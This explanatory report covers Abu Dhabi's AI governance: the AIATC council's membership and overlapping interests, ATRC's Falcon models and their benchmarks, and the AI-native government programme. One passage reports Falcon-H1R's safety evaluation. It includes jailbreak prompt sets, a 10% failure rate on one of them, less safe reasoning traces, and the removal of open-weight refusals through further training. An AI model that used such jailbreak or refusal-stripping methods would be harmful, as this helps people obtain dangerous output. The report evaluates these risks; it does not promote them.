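# Abu Dhabi's AI institutions: the research council, the AI council, the AI-native government programme and ADGM

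## Who decides AI policy in Abu Dhabi?

Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It holds most of the country's oil, has its own government alongside the federal one, and has built its own institutions for artificial intelligence since 2020. The most senior of these is the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), created in January 2024 to set the emirate's AI policy and investment strategy. Its members are eleven men, several of whom also run the funds that pay for AI in Abu Dhabi, and two of whom lead the emirate's main AI company.

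### The emirate and the federation

The UAE's constitution reserves some subjects for the federation, including defence, foreign affairs and the main criminal, civil and commercial codes. The emirates keep all other powers, and each owns its oil and gas. Abu Dhabi can therefore fund research, found companies and rebuild its administration without federal approval, but it could not write its own criminal code for the misuse of AI.

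The federal government has a separate AI body, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, under Vice President Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed. In May 2026, it reviewed how ready the federal ministries were for agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, according to Sharjah24's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs AI Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026). By October it was discussing the results of connecting those ministries to a shared system, FedAI, according to the newspaper Al Bayan's *منصور بن زايد يترأس المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية* (2026). At the same meeting, it considered proposed federal laws on tax and on strategic stocks of basic goods. The council's AI work concerns the federal ministries, and Abu Dhabi's own departments have a separate programme.

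The two levels are easy to confuse because Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed heads both, as president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi. Official notices mark his emirate business with the phrase "in his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi". Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, classes the law that created the AIATC as national, but it is an emirate law.

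Abu Dhabi's ruler issues the emirate's laws, and it has no elected legislature. The Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, approves laws before he signs them. For example, the preamble to a prisons law in the March 2024 issue of the Official Gazette, Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2024), records the council's approval. The ruler's son, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chairs the council, which also approves large public programmes. In September 2026, at its first meeting to use an agentic AI platform, the council expanded a liveability strategy and a nurseries project, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic* (2026).

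Five other organisations recur in the emirate's AI policy. The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), founded in 2020, directs and funds applied research. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) runs the programme to build AI into the emirate's whole administration by 2027. Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) is a financial free zone with its own civil and commercial law, courts and regulators. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose subsidiaries supply the government. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign investors, is a state company that invests public wealth at home and abroad.

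### A law known from its summaries

Sheikh Mohamed issued the law creating the AIATC on 22 January 2024. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate government's press arm, announced that the council would develop and implement policies and strategies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and "advanced technology", a term it left undefined. According to a fuller list of tasks from Digital Policy Alert, the council draws up plans for financing, investment and research with local and foreign partners. It chooses investment priorities, and the mechanisms for research and development. It can also start and carry out investment and research initiatives, and develop the digital infrastructure they need.

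These are planning and investment tasks. Neither account mentions a power to license AI systems, inspect them or fine the companies that make them.

Later descriptions of the council's authority differ. Economy Middle East's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, on the change of membership in February 2025, describes the council as both regulating AI and developing policy for it. That autumn, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2025) described its job more modestly, as "proposing targeted policies". A year later, a state news agency report, published by Al Bayan as *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026), called it the highest authority in Abu Dhabi for AI projects, investments and research. One would need the text of the law to know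 whether the AIATC proposes policies or has the final say on them.

That text is hard to find. The Official Gazette publishes the ruler's new laws and decrees every month, according to Abu Dhabi Government's *Policies and Legislations*. The law that set up DGE, Law No. 14 of 2023, appears in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023). The law that set up the AIATC is not in the February, March or June 2024 issues. The February issue contains no laws, the March issue contains only No. 4, on prisons, and the June issue contains only No. 6, on the Judicial Department. The AIATC law was signed on 22 January, so it more likely appeared in the January issue. The numbering allows for this, since Nos. 1 to 3 presumably came before March.

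The gazette may well contain the law, but neither the Media Office's announcement nor Digital Policy Alert gives a number for it. Even Lexis' *Abu Dhabi* (2024), from a legal publisher, relies on a report in the magazine Arabian Business. Public discussion of the law has relied on a few paragraphs of official summary. The council's decisions are even harder to examine, because its published record consists of announcements and short accounts of meetings, with no minutes, votes or numbered resolutions.

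### Eleven members and their other jobs

The council began with six members. The ruler added three when he reconstituted it on 12 February 2025, the date given in the law firm Akin's note *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). He reconstituted it again in October 2025. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* lists two further members and gives Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a member from the start, the new title of secretary general. All eleven members attended the meeting of 6 October 2026, so the membership had not changed in the year between.

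Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (January 2024) gives the fullest account of the founders' other jobs. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) added several more. The table gives a year for posts that people may have since left.

| Member | Joined | Other posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
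| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman | January 2024 | Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi; UAE national security adviser (2025); chairman of G42, of the sovereign fund ADIA (2026), and of the holding companies IHC and ADQ (2024) |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, vice chairman | January 2024 | Crown prince; chairman of the Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak, secretary general | January 2024 | Managing director and group chief executive of Mubadala (2024); chairman of the Executive Affairs Authority (2025) |
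| Jassem Al Zaabi | January 2024 | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance; vice chairman of the UAE central bank (both 2024) |
| Faisal Al Bannai | January 2024 | Secretary general of ATRC; chairman of the state defence group EDGE (both 2024) |
| Peng Xiao | January 2024 | Group chief executive of G42 |
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | February 2025 | None given in the council's notices |
| Sultan Al Jaber | February 2025 | Federal minister of industry and advanced technology; head of the state oil company ADNOC (2025) |
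| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | February 2025 | Federal minister of investment; chief executive of ADQ (2025) |
| Humaid Abushibs | October 2025 | President of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal auditor (2025) |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | October 2025 | Chairman of DGE (2025) |

Sheikh Tahnoon, a brother of the ruler, has by far the widest reach. Besides the AIATC, he chairs an investment affairs council that oversees the emirate's strategic investors. In June 2026 that council reviewed the first-quarter results of ADIA, Mubadala, ADNOC and a newer holding company, L'imad, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported in *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع* (2026). ADQ was not among them, so the 2024 record of him as its chairman may be out of date. He was still chairing ADIA's board in November 2026, according to Aletihad's *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون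 بن زايد* (2026).

The same few people who set AI policy also invest in AI, buy it for the government and supply it. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the body that sets the policy and the company with the most to gain from it. Al Mubarak runs a fund that invests in AI. Al Kuttab's department buys AI systems for the government, partly from G42 companies, and Al Bannai's research council builds models. Peng Xiao also sits on the policy body, but his only other post on record is chief executive of G42, a supplier in the market that the policy covers. Official lists call him "Mr", while the sheikhs are "His Highness" and the other members "His Excellency".

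### From MGX to the meetings of 2026

The council's best-documented act came seven weeks after the law that established it. On 11 March 2024 it announced the creation of MGX, a company that invests in AI and other advanced technology, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three of the council's six members at the time led one of these partners. One ran Mubadala, one chaired G42 and one was G42's chief executive. Sheikh Tahnoon later chaired MGX as well, and presided over its first board meeting of 2025, according to a headline beside Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025).

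Since then the public record has consisted mostly of accounts of meetings. At the 4 June 2025 meeting, members heard updates from ADQ, ATRC and the telecoms company e&, and discussed how to attract AI companies and skilled people, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed*. The next account, The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews plans to become world's first AI-* (2025), appeared on 1 October. It describes a meeting at which the council reviewed the government's digital strategy for 2025–2027 and heard briefings from ADQ, ADNOC, DGE and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

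Many of these briefings came from organisations that council members run. Al Bannai is ATRC's secretary general, Al Jaber heads ADNOC and Al Suwaidi ran ADQ. Al Kuttab joined the council three weeks after DGE gave its briefing. The briefings are a sensible way to keep everyone informed but a weak way to find out that a project is going badly, since in several cases the members who would need to hear the bad news are responsible for the project.

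On 6 October 2026, members reviewed progress on the UAE–US AI campus, a very large data-centre site that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, and support for open-source models. They also looked at the plan for a fully AI-based government by 2027. Sheikh Tahnoon told them that the emirate aimed to help develop AI as well as adopt it. Al Bayan reported no decision from the meeting.

None of these accounts mentions a rule, a technical standard or a safety policy from the council. The council has published no requirement to test a model before release, report an incident or let an outsider audit a system. It may have approved such requirements privately, but companies can hardly follow requirements they have not seen, and the public could not check whether anyone had followed them. A company in Abu Dhabi has to look to federal law for binding rules on AI or, if it is inside the free zone, to ADGM's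 regulators.

### For and against the concentration of power

Middle East AI News made the case for the council in the week it was created. Every sovereign fund in Abu Dhabi was investing more in technology and research spending was growing across many separate bodies, it said, so there was good reason to tie all of it to the emirate's development policy. It also argued that Abu Dhabi needed other countries to see its technology sector as a possible partner rather than an opponent, which required close alignment with foreign policy at the highest level. Having a national security adviser as chair fits this reasoning well. At the October 2026 meeting, Sheikh Tahnoon stressed coordination, calling it a priority to steer investment, research and international partnerships towards a scientific and technological base in the emirate.

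MGX is the best evidence for this view. Few governments could pass a law, appoint a council and announce a global investment company within seven weeks, and it surely helped that the heads of both founding partners already sat on the council. The emirate also has the capital to act on what the council decides. But nobody can show how much of this depended on the overlap. Mubadala and G42 might have founded MGX just as quickly if the ruler had told them to, without G42's executives helping to set public policy.

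The case against this arrangement starts from the principle that governments should keep their role as owner of companies separate from functions, such as market regulation, that affect the conditions those companies face. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, gives this advice in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises. The principle fits the AIATC closely, although the OECD was not writing about it and the UAE is not a member. A foreign company competing with G42 for government work would face a rival whose chairman leads the council that reviews the digital strategy and whose chief executive takes part in its work. If a G42 system failed and did serious harm, G42's chairman would also lead the council expected to tighten policy.

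There are few outside checks. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, holds that executive, legislative and judicial power in the UAE ultimately rests with the hereditary rulers. In Abu Dhabi the same ruler issues the council's law and appoints its members. Abushibs, who heads the federal auditor, may bring some scrutiny from within, although auditors are badly placed to audit policies they helped to make.

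There is no documented case of the council bending a decision in G42's favour. The objection is based on the council's structure and on the fact that an outsider could not detect such a case. For example, it is not publicly known whether Sheikh Tahnoon and Peng Xiao took part in the decision to make G42 a founding partner of MGX. A published rule on when members must step aside would answer part of the objection and barely slow decisions, but no such rule is on record.

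## What does the Advanced Technology Research Council do, and what has it produced?

ATRC decides which applied research Abu Dhabi's government pays for, and does much of it through its own laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). TII is best known for Falcon, a family of AI models it has released since 2023. Most are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. ATRC is older than the AIATC, and its public founding law makes it much easier to describe.

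### A research council with a published law

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued Law No. 14 of 2020 on 20 May, and the Abu Dhabi government published it in the Official Gazette eleven days later. The law makes ATRC a separate legal person, which can sign contracts and appear in court in its own name, but attaches it to the Executive Council. The Executive Council can move ATRC to another parent body and add, remove or transfer its functions.

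ATRC proposes the emirate's general policy on advanced technology research, and the Executive Council approves it. ATRC sets the research priorities within the government's overall direction. It runs programmes, approves grants to universities and individuals, and can found companies, laboratories and incubators. The legal definition of its field covers AI and robotics, as well as aerospace, food, medicines, construction and energy.

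Most of this overlaps with the AIATC's later mandate to choose investment priorities and the mechanisms for research. It is unclear which body would have the final say if they disagreed about AI, though ATRC's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also sits on the AIATC.

ATRC gets its money from an annual government appropriation, its own investments, and grants and other outside funding. The Executive Council approves the budget, and ATRC must send it a report on spending and progress every three months. The law does not require ATRC to publish these reports. Its spending on Falcon is not publicly known, so it is hard to judge whether the models are worth the money.

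Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed chaired the first board, appointed in 2020. The other members were Sara Musallam, Mohammed Al Shorafa Al Hammadi, Shaikha Al Dhaheri and the secretary general. Their three-year terms ended in May 2023 unless they were renewed, so this list may well be out of date. If Sheikh Khaled is still chairman, he submits ATRC's plans to an Executive Council that he also chairs. Al Bannai, appointed on the same day as the board, was still secretary general in October 2026.

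### From research challenge to company

ATRC has three arms, none of which appears in the law. ASPIRE sets challenges and funds people to solve them, TII does research, and VentureOne turns results into companies. For example, ASPIRE runs the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, in which teams write software for identical driverless racing cars.

TII had ten research centres in May 2025, according to Amazon's announcement of a partnership with the institute. They cover AI and digital science, autonomous robotics, cryptography, quantum research, secure systems, advanced materials, biotechnology, renewable energy, directed energy, and propulsion and space. Several of these fields have obvious military uses. Directed-energy research covers lasers and high-power microwaves, which can disable drones, and rocket engine research can be used for missiles as well as satellites. Al Bannai chaired the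 state defence group EDGE as recently as 2024, which would have made it easier to put the research to military use.

Falcon is the easiest project to follow from laboratory to market, although it seems to have started at TII rather than with an ASPIRE challenge. TII trained the first models and released them in 2023. In November of that year, ATRC launched a company, AI71, to build commercial products on them. In May 2025, TII and AI71 agreed to work with Amazon's cloud business, which offered Falcon to its customers through an online marketplace for AI models. There is no public figure for what AI71 earns from Falcon.

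### Falcon gets smaller

The largest of the 2023 models, Falcon-180B, had 180 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. It was then among the largest open-weight models in the world. TII has since released smaller models. Falcon 2, released in 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and TII said the four Falcon 3 models could run on laptops. The Falcon-H1 models, released in May 2025, range from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters.

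Most of the 2026 releases are even smaller. In January, TII released Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and a set of Arabic models described in TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026). It has also tried models with only 90 million parameters, each trained for one kind of task, according to Middle East AI News' *TII releases 15 tiny Falcon language models*. Falcon Perception, also released in 2026, identifies objects in images.

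In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*, Hakim Hacid, TII's chief AI researcher, said TII deliberately puts efficiency ahead of scale. This is a reasonable choice for a laboratory that cannot outspend the American and Chinese companies. It also means Falcon, which competed with the largest open-weight models in 2023, no longer does.

### How Falcon-H1 works

Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with all the tokens before it. A text twice as long therefore needs about four times as many comparisons, and the model has to keep more in memory as the text grows.

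State-space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text and updating it after every token, so the work per token stays the same however long the text is. The summary can lose exact details, though. TII had already built a model entirely from state-space layers, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens and described in *Falcon Mamba*.

Each layer of Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state-space component side by side on the same input, then joins their outputs. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2025), in *Falcon-H1*, explain that earlier hybrids usually placed the two one after the other. Their design uses a small amount of attention for precise recall, while the state-space part does most of the processing.

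To find the right proportions, the team trained test models of about 1.2 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each. They divided each layer's capacity into eight parts and tried all 21 ways of sharing them among attention, the state-space component and the ordinary processing that follows. The models performed best when attention got one part, the smallest share tested. The finished 7-billion-parameter model has 12 attention heads (units that work in parallel) and 24 state-space heads in each layer.

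The speed advantage depends on the job. In TII's tests, Falcon-H1R, which has the same architecture, produced text 20% to 100% faster than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-8B when handling many requests with long answers. The advantage should be smaller for someone asking short questions one at a time.

The training data is unusual too. The 34-billion-parameter model trained on about 18 trillion tokens and the 7-billion one on about 12 trillion. Raw web text fell from 40% of the larger model's mix at the start to less than 15% by the end. By then, just over half the mix was web pages, books, code and mathematics that AI models had rewritten to be clearer and denser. The team also reused its best material many times. It introduced difficult mathematics from the beginning, which worked better than saving it for later.

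Zuo and colleagues report that the 34-billion-parameter version rivals or beats Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, despite being about half the size and using "a fraction of the data". Falcon is about half the size of the last two, but slightly larger than Qwen3-32B. The data claim is weaker, because Falcon used about as much data as Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5, which their developers say were trained on about 15 trillion and 18 trillion tokens respectively.

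### Strong at mathematics, weaker as an agent

Falcon-H1R writes out long reasoning before it answers. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (*Falcon-H1R*, 2026) built it from the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 in two steps. First they trained it on 3.1 million examples, many of them long worked solutions generated by another AI model. Then they had it attempt a set of mathematics problems, 16 times each, and adjusted it towards the attempts that earned the highest rewards. Most of the improvement came from the first step. The second raised its score on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, from 79.6% to 83.1%.

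The table compares Falcon-H1R with Qwen3-8B, ServiceNow's Apriel-1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All scores are percentages from Chaabane and colleagues. They took the Apriel and GPT-OSS scores in the last two rows from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

| Test | Falcon-H1R (7B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Apriel-1.5 (15B) | GPT-OSS (20B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 83.1 | 65.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
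| AMO-Bench, olympiad mathematics | 36.3 | 14.1 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 68.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 72.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 61.3 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 61.2 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 53.4 | 35.3 | 55.8 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom, customer-service tasks | 25.4 | 27.8 | 68.4 | 60.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, command-line tasks | 4.9 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

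Falcon-H1R's mathematics results are impressive for its size. On olympiad problems it beat every model in the comparison by at least ten points, including one with 47 billion parameters. But it did badly on tasks that require an AI agent to use tools or carry out several steps, so the claim that it "consistently" matches or beats larger models goes too far. Those tasks are also closer than olympiad problems to what a government department would want from it. The paper's text ranks it second on IFBench, but the paper's table lists it third.

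Falcon-H1R also scored 96.7% on AIME 2025, or 29 of 30 problems, using a method called DeepConf. The method makes up to 512 attempts at each problem, drops those in which the model shows low confidence and takes a vote among the rest. This took about 95 million tokens, or roughly 3 million per problem, which is a lot of computing for a school competition. A rival of similar size used 174.5 million tokens and scored lower.

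The AIME problems were public well before the model came out. Chaabane and colleagues searched their training data for exact copies of the test questions and found almost none. This search would miss reworded problems, so contamination is less likely but still possible.

### Emirati Arabic and the missing rankings

TII's newest language models, whose release Al Bayan reported on 7 October 2026, are Falcon-Emirati for dialect, Falcon-ASR for speech and an Arabic version of Falcon-OCR for documents. Falcon-Emirati has 7 billion parameters. TII made it by further training Falcon-H1-Arabic on Emirati material, standard Arabic texts about the UAE's culture, and synthetic data. Hacid later told the state-run Emirates News Agency, in remarks that Al Bayan republished, that TII developed the model because existing ones could recognise Emirati words without necessarily capturing what the speaker meant.

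It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, ahead of all the open-source models in TII's comparison. Falcon-ASR, a speech-to-text model with only 1.6 billion parameters, covers six language varieties, including Emirati Arabic. TII found that it beat a general model with 30 billion parameters on Emirati speech. These are probably TII's most distinctive current products, because few foreign companies have much reason to perfect models for a dialect with so few speakers.

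Falcon is harder to compare with the leading open-weight models, because there seems to be no independent ranking from 2026 that includes both, and TII ran most of the tests behind its claims. TII also chose modest models for comparison. The 2026 paper compares Falcon-H1R with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but not with R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. The evidence supports ranking Falcon high among small models, at least in mathematics, but not among the best open-weight models of any size.

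### Safety tests and licences

TII publishes more on safety than the AIATC does, though its publications cover only part of the subject. Chaabane and colleagues gave Falcon-H1R 81,970 prompts from public safety tests, including requests for harmful content and "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Llama Guard 3, an automated classifier from Meta, rated 98.2% of the final answers safe and roughly 1,500 unsafe. The worst result was on a set of 50 jailbreak prompts, where 10% of answers failed.

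The written reasoning did worse, with 92.6% rated safe. Chaabane and colleagues argue that this is not a failure, because a model may need to discuss why a request is harmful before refusing it. That is plausible for many cases, but the classifier's scores alone don't show whether the reasoning is part of a careful refusal or contains usable instructions. They suggest that organisations show users only the final answer, though anyone who downloads the model can still read the reasoning.

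The tests also measure how the model responds as released, but a user can remove an open-weight model's refusals through further training. The safety appendix does not measure how much the model could then help someone do harm, which is the more important question.

TII's licences are generous but come with conditions. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes a licence based on Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, plus an acceptable use policy. TII released Falcon-H1 under the later TII Falcon License, which Zuo and colleagues call a permissive open-source licence. A licence with a binding use policy is not strictly open source, because open-source licences may not restrict what people use the software for. TII would also struggle to enforce such a policy, since it cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

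Not all Falcon models are open. The first Falcon Arabic was not available for download at launch, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. The October 2026 announcement offered Falcon-Emirati through TII's chat service and did not mention downloadable weights.

### Why give the models away?

The main official reasons for openness, as Hacid told the Emirates News Agency, are that sharing models, tests and research builds trust, attracts talented people and lets others build on the results. The point about talent makes sense for Abu Dhabi, which has plenty of capital but a small population and has to recruit many of its researchers from abroad. A scientist is more likely to join a laboratory whose work other scientists can use. It is hard to tell how many people have come because of Falcon rather than for the salaries.

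Al Bannai stresses independence, saying at the October launch that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to develop them further and set its own priorities. A foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a service, and it has little reason to care about Emirati dialect. These are reasons to build models, but they don't explain giving them away. The emirate also wouldn't need to build its own just to have a model that nobody could switch off, because it could download a free American or Chinese one.

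The independence is also partial. Amazon says the Falcon models were trained on its cloud infrastructure, and TII trained Falcon-H1R on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls. TII does have the skill to train a model, which would still be useful if it had to change suppliers. Abu Dhabi's government continues to use OpenAI and Microsoft products.

TII's partnerships with foreign organisations bring it expertise and attention but do little to make it more independent. In September 2025 it set up a joint laboratory with Nvidia, which Hacid called the first of its kind in the Middle East, to work on AI models and robots, including humanoid ones. Nvidia says TII engineers have also added support for Falcon-H1's design to Nvidia's Megatron training software. In January 2026 TII set up a centre with the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting.

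There is little evidence that people use Falcon. In June 2026, the page for TII's *Falcon H1 7B Base* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, showed 691 downloads in a month, which is very few for a model from a national laboratory. However, most users would choose a different version, one already trained to follow instructions, and the count leaves out anyone using Falcon through other services, such as Amazon's.

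Falcon also has rivals within Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 the emirate's AI university introduced K2 Horizon, six models presented as the world's largest "fully open" ones, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. "Fully open" normally means publishing the training data and code along with the weights, whereas Falcon-H1's training mix includes proprietary data. A month later the university and G42's subsidiary Inception42 released Jais 3, an Arabic model that covers dialects from 19 countries, according to Arafa (2026) in *Talking your language*.

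Abu Dhabi's institutions are therefore developing at least three families of open or Arabic models. Some rivalry may be healthy, and the university has students to train, but the teams behind these models compete for the same scarce researchers and computing power. ATRC and the AIATC exist to settle questions such as whether the emirate needs them all.

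## What is an "AI-native" government, and how far has Abu Dhabi got?

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) uses "AI-native" to describe a government with AI built into all its systems and services. It aims to make Abu Dhabi the first such government by 2027 and is near the end of the second year of a three-year plan. It has a widely used app, more than 100 uses of AI across the administration and a new pilot that checks food imports against the regulations, but it has not published results for several of its main targets.

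### Targets for 2027

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) launched the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027 in January 2025, with AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) to spend. According to DGE's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, the department aims to run all government operations on sovereign cloud computing, which the state keeps under its own legal and technical control. It also aims to digitise and automate all government processes and introduce more than 200 AI solutions. DGE expects the strategy to add over AED 24 billion to the emirate's GDP by 2027 and create more than 5,000 jobs.

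The meaning of "AI-native" has shifted. At the launch, DGE's chairman, Ahmed Al Kuttab, spoke of integrating AI across all government systems. By August 2026 he was promising a government with AI central to every decision and service, as بيومي (2026) reported in *%95 نسبة إنجاز موظفي حكومة أبوظبي التدريب على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. DGE also uses the term "domain rewiring" for redesigning a whole area of work, such as procurement, as if the government were starting today with AI.

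Domain rewiring is the most demanding of these ideas, because a department could digitise a pointless form and still count it towards the automation target. DGE has not announced a test for when the emirate has become AI-native, so it can largely decide that for itself.

### The cloud, the app and the staff

The government formed DGE in 2023 by merging the bodies in charge of digital services, personnel, staff training and TAMM, the app residents use to deal with the government. One department can therefore choose the technology, train the staff and design the services.

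The rest of the programme depends on cloud computing. In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and G42's subsidiary Core42 for a system that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day. Core42's service runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and adds controls meant to keep the government in charge of its data. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and the AIATC, attended the signing. The announcement includes no price and no information about competing bids.

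TAMM, Arabic for "consider it done", replaced dozens of separate government portals. In *TAMM & AI in Government* (Yovchev, 2026), Wesam Lootah, who runs digital government at DGE, said TAMM offered more than 1,170 services by October 2026. Some come from private companies, including a bank and a driving school.

AutoGov, which DGE added to TAMM in October 2025, handles recurring tasks such as licence renewals, utility bills and routine medical appointments. When a car registration is about to expire, for example, and the owner has agreed in advance, AutoGov checks that the owner is still eligible, coordinates with the departments involved, renews the registration and pays the fee. Ruba Al Hassan, DGE's head of strategy, said, "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it" (Rashid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*).

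Much of this is closer to a standing bank payment than to advanced AI. The hard part is getting several departments' systems to work together, which Lootah calls first an organisational problem and then a technical one.

Within government, DGE has concentrated on training and standard tools. DGE says that over 95% of more than 30,000 employees had completed AI training by September 2025. In July 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) said it had brought the number of licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, to 35,000. It also wants more than 1,000 AI agents across the public sector, for jobs such as processing documents and answering residents' questions.

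Every government body now has a Chief Data and AI Officer, responsible for both adopting AI and governing it. This makes it clear whom to ask when a system fails. But the officer who is supposed to spread AI through the department must also decide when a system isn't safe enough to use.

### How the system checks a food import

Machine-Readable Government comes closest to Al Kuttab's idea of AI in every decision. DGE and OpenAI announced it on 2 November 2026, having started working together early in the year, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). The Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority is already using the first pilot, with help from G42's subsidiary Inception42.

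Saud Al Dhawyani, who runs DGE's cloud and infrastructure, used coffee beans as his example at the GITEX technology fair in December, Pereira (2026) reported in *AI-native state*. A shipment might go through the following steps, though the rule about certificates is invented here for illustration:

1. Before any application arrives, the system turns the written regulations into conditions that software can check. "Imported coffee must have a valid certificate of origin" becomes two conditions: there is a certificate, and it has not expired.
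2. The importer applies for a permit, and the system compares the application with every condition that covers coffee.
3. The system gives an official its assessment, with each finding linked to the clause behind it. If the certificate has expired, the official can see which condition failed and which rule requires it.
4. The official approves or refuses the import and is accountable for the decision.

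Al Dhawyani said that clearance once took days and now takes minutes. DGE has not published the pilot's error rate or the number of permits in it.

The system runs on specialised chips in UAE data centres, under an OpenAI service called inference residency ("inference" means running a trained model). The government owns the data the system generates, and nobody may use that data to train AI models, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026).

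When the service opened in August, it supported only GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-5.6 models, and tasks such as authentication and analytics could still take place abroad, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. OpenAI may have changed this since, but "processed in the UAE" does not necessarily mean that all data stays in the country.

Linking each finding to a clause is a good design because an official can check the rule instead of trusting the machine. But the system could still cite the right clause and misapply it. It isn't clear from the official accounts how much of the checking relies on fixed rules and how much on a language model. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, whereas a language model can misread a document. Turning regulations into conditions also involves interpretation, since someone has to decide, for example, what counts as "adequate" labelling.

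The common format can also help officials find rules that overlap or conflict between departments, and test a proposed change before it takes effect. This may be as valuable as faster permits.

DGE plans to extend the system to construction permits, business and freelance licences, procurement and personnel rules. It does not intend the system to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. It is unclear whether these limits would cover freelance licences, which determine whether some people can earn a living.

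OpenAI signed three other agreements in Abu Dhabi that day, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026). Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments, and the oil company ADNOC will use them across its operations. Inception42 is a partner in both deals and has its own five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and education, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

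### Targets and results

Almost all the published figures come from DGE or its officials. The table sets the strategy's targets beside the latest ones.

| Target | Latest result | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AED 13 billion invested | No figure for spending so far | |
| All operations on sovereign cloud | No figure | DGE has announced contracts and data centres, but not the share of operations moved |
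| All processes digitised and automated | No figure for the whole government | TAMM completes 96% of its transactions "autonomously", according to Lootah in Yovchev |
| Over 200 AI solutions | More than 100 live "use cases" and about 200 in the pipeline (December 2026) | Al Dhawyani's count, in Pereira |
| Over 5,000 jobs | No figure | Still a forecast in August 2026 |
| Over AED 24 billion added to GDP | No figure | Still a forecast in August 2026 |

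In September 2025, DGE reported more than 100 use cases in more than 40 government bodies. It gave the same figure in February, October and December 2026. The true number may have risen, since "more than 100" could mean 101 or 190, but the published figures show no increase.

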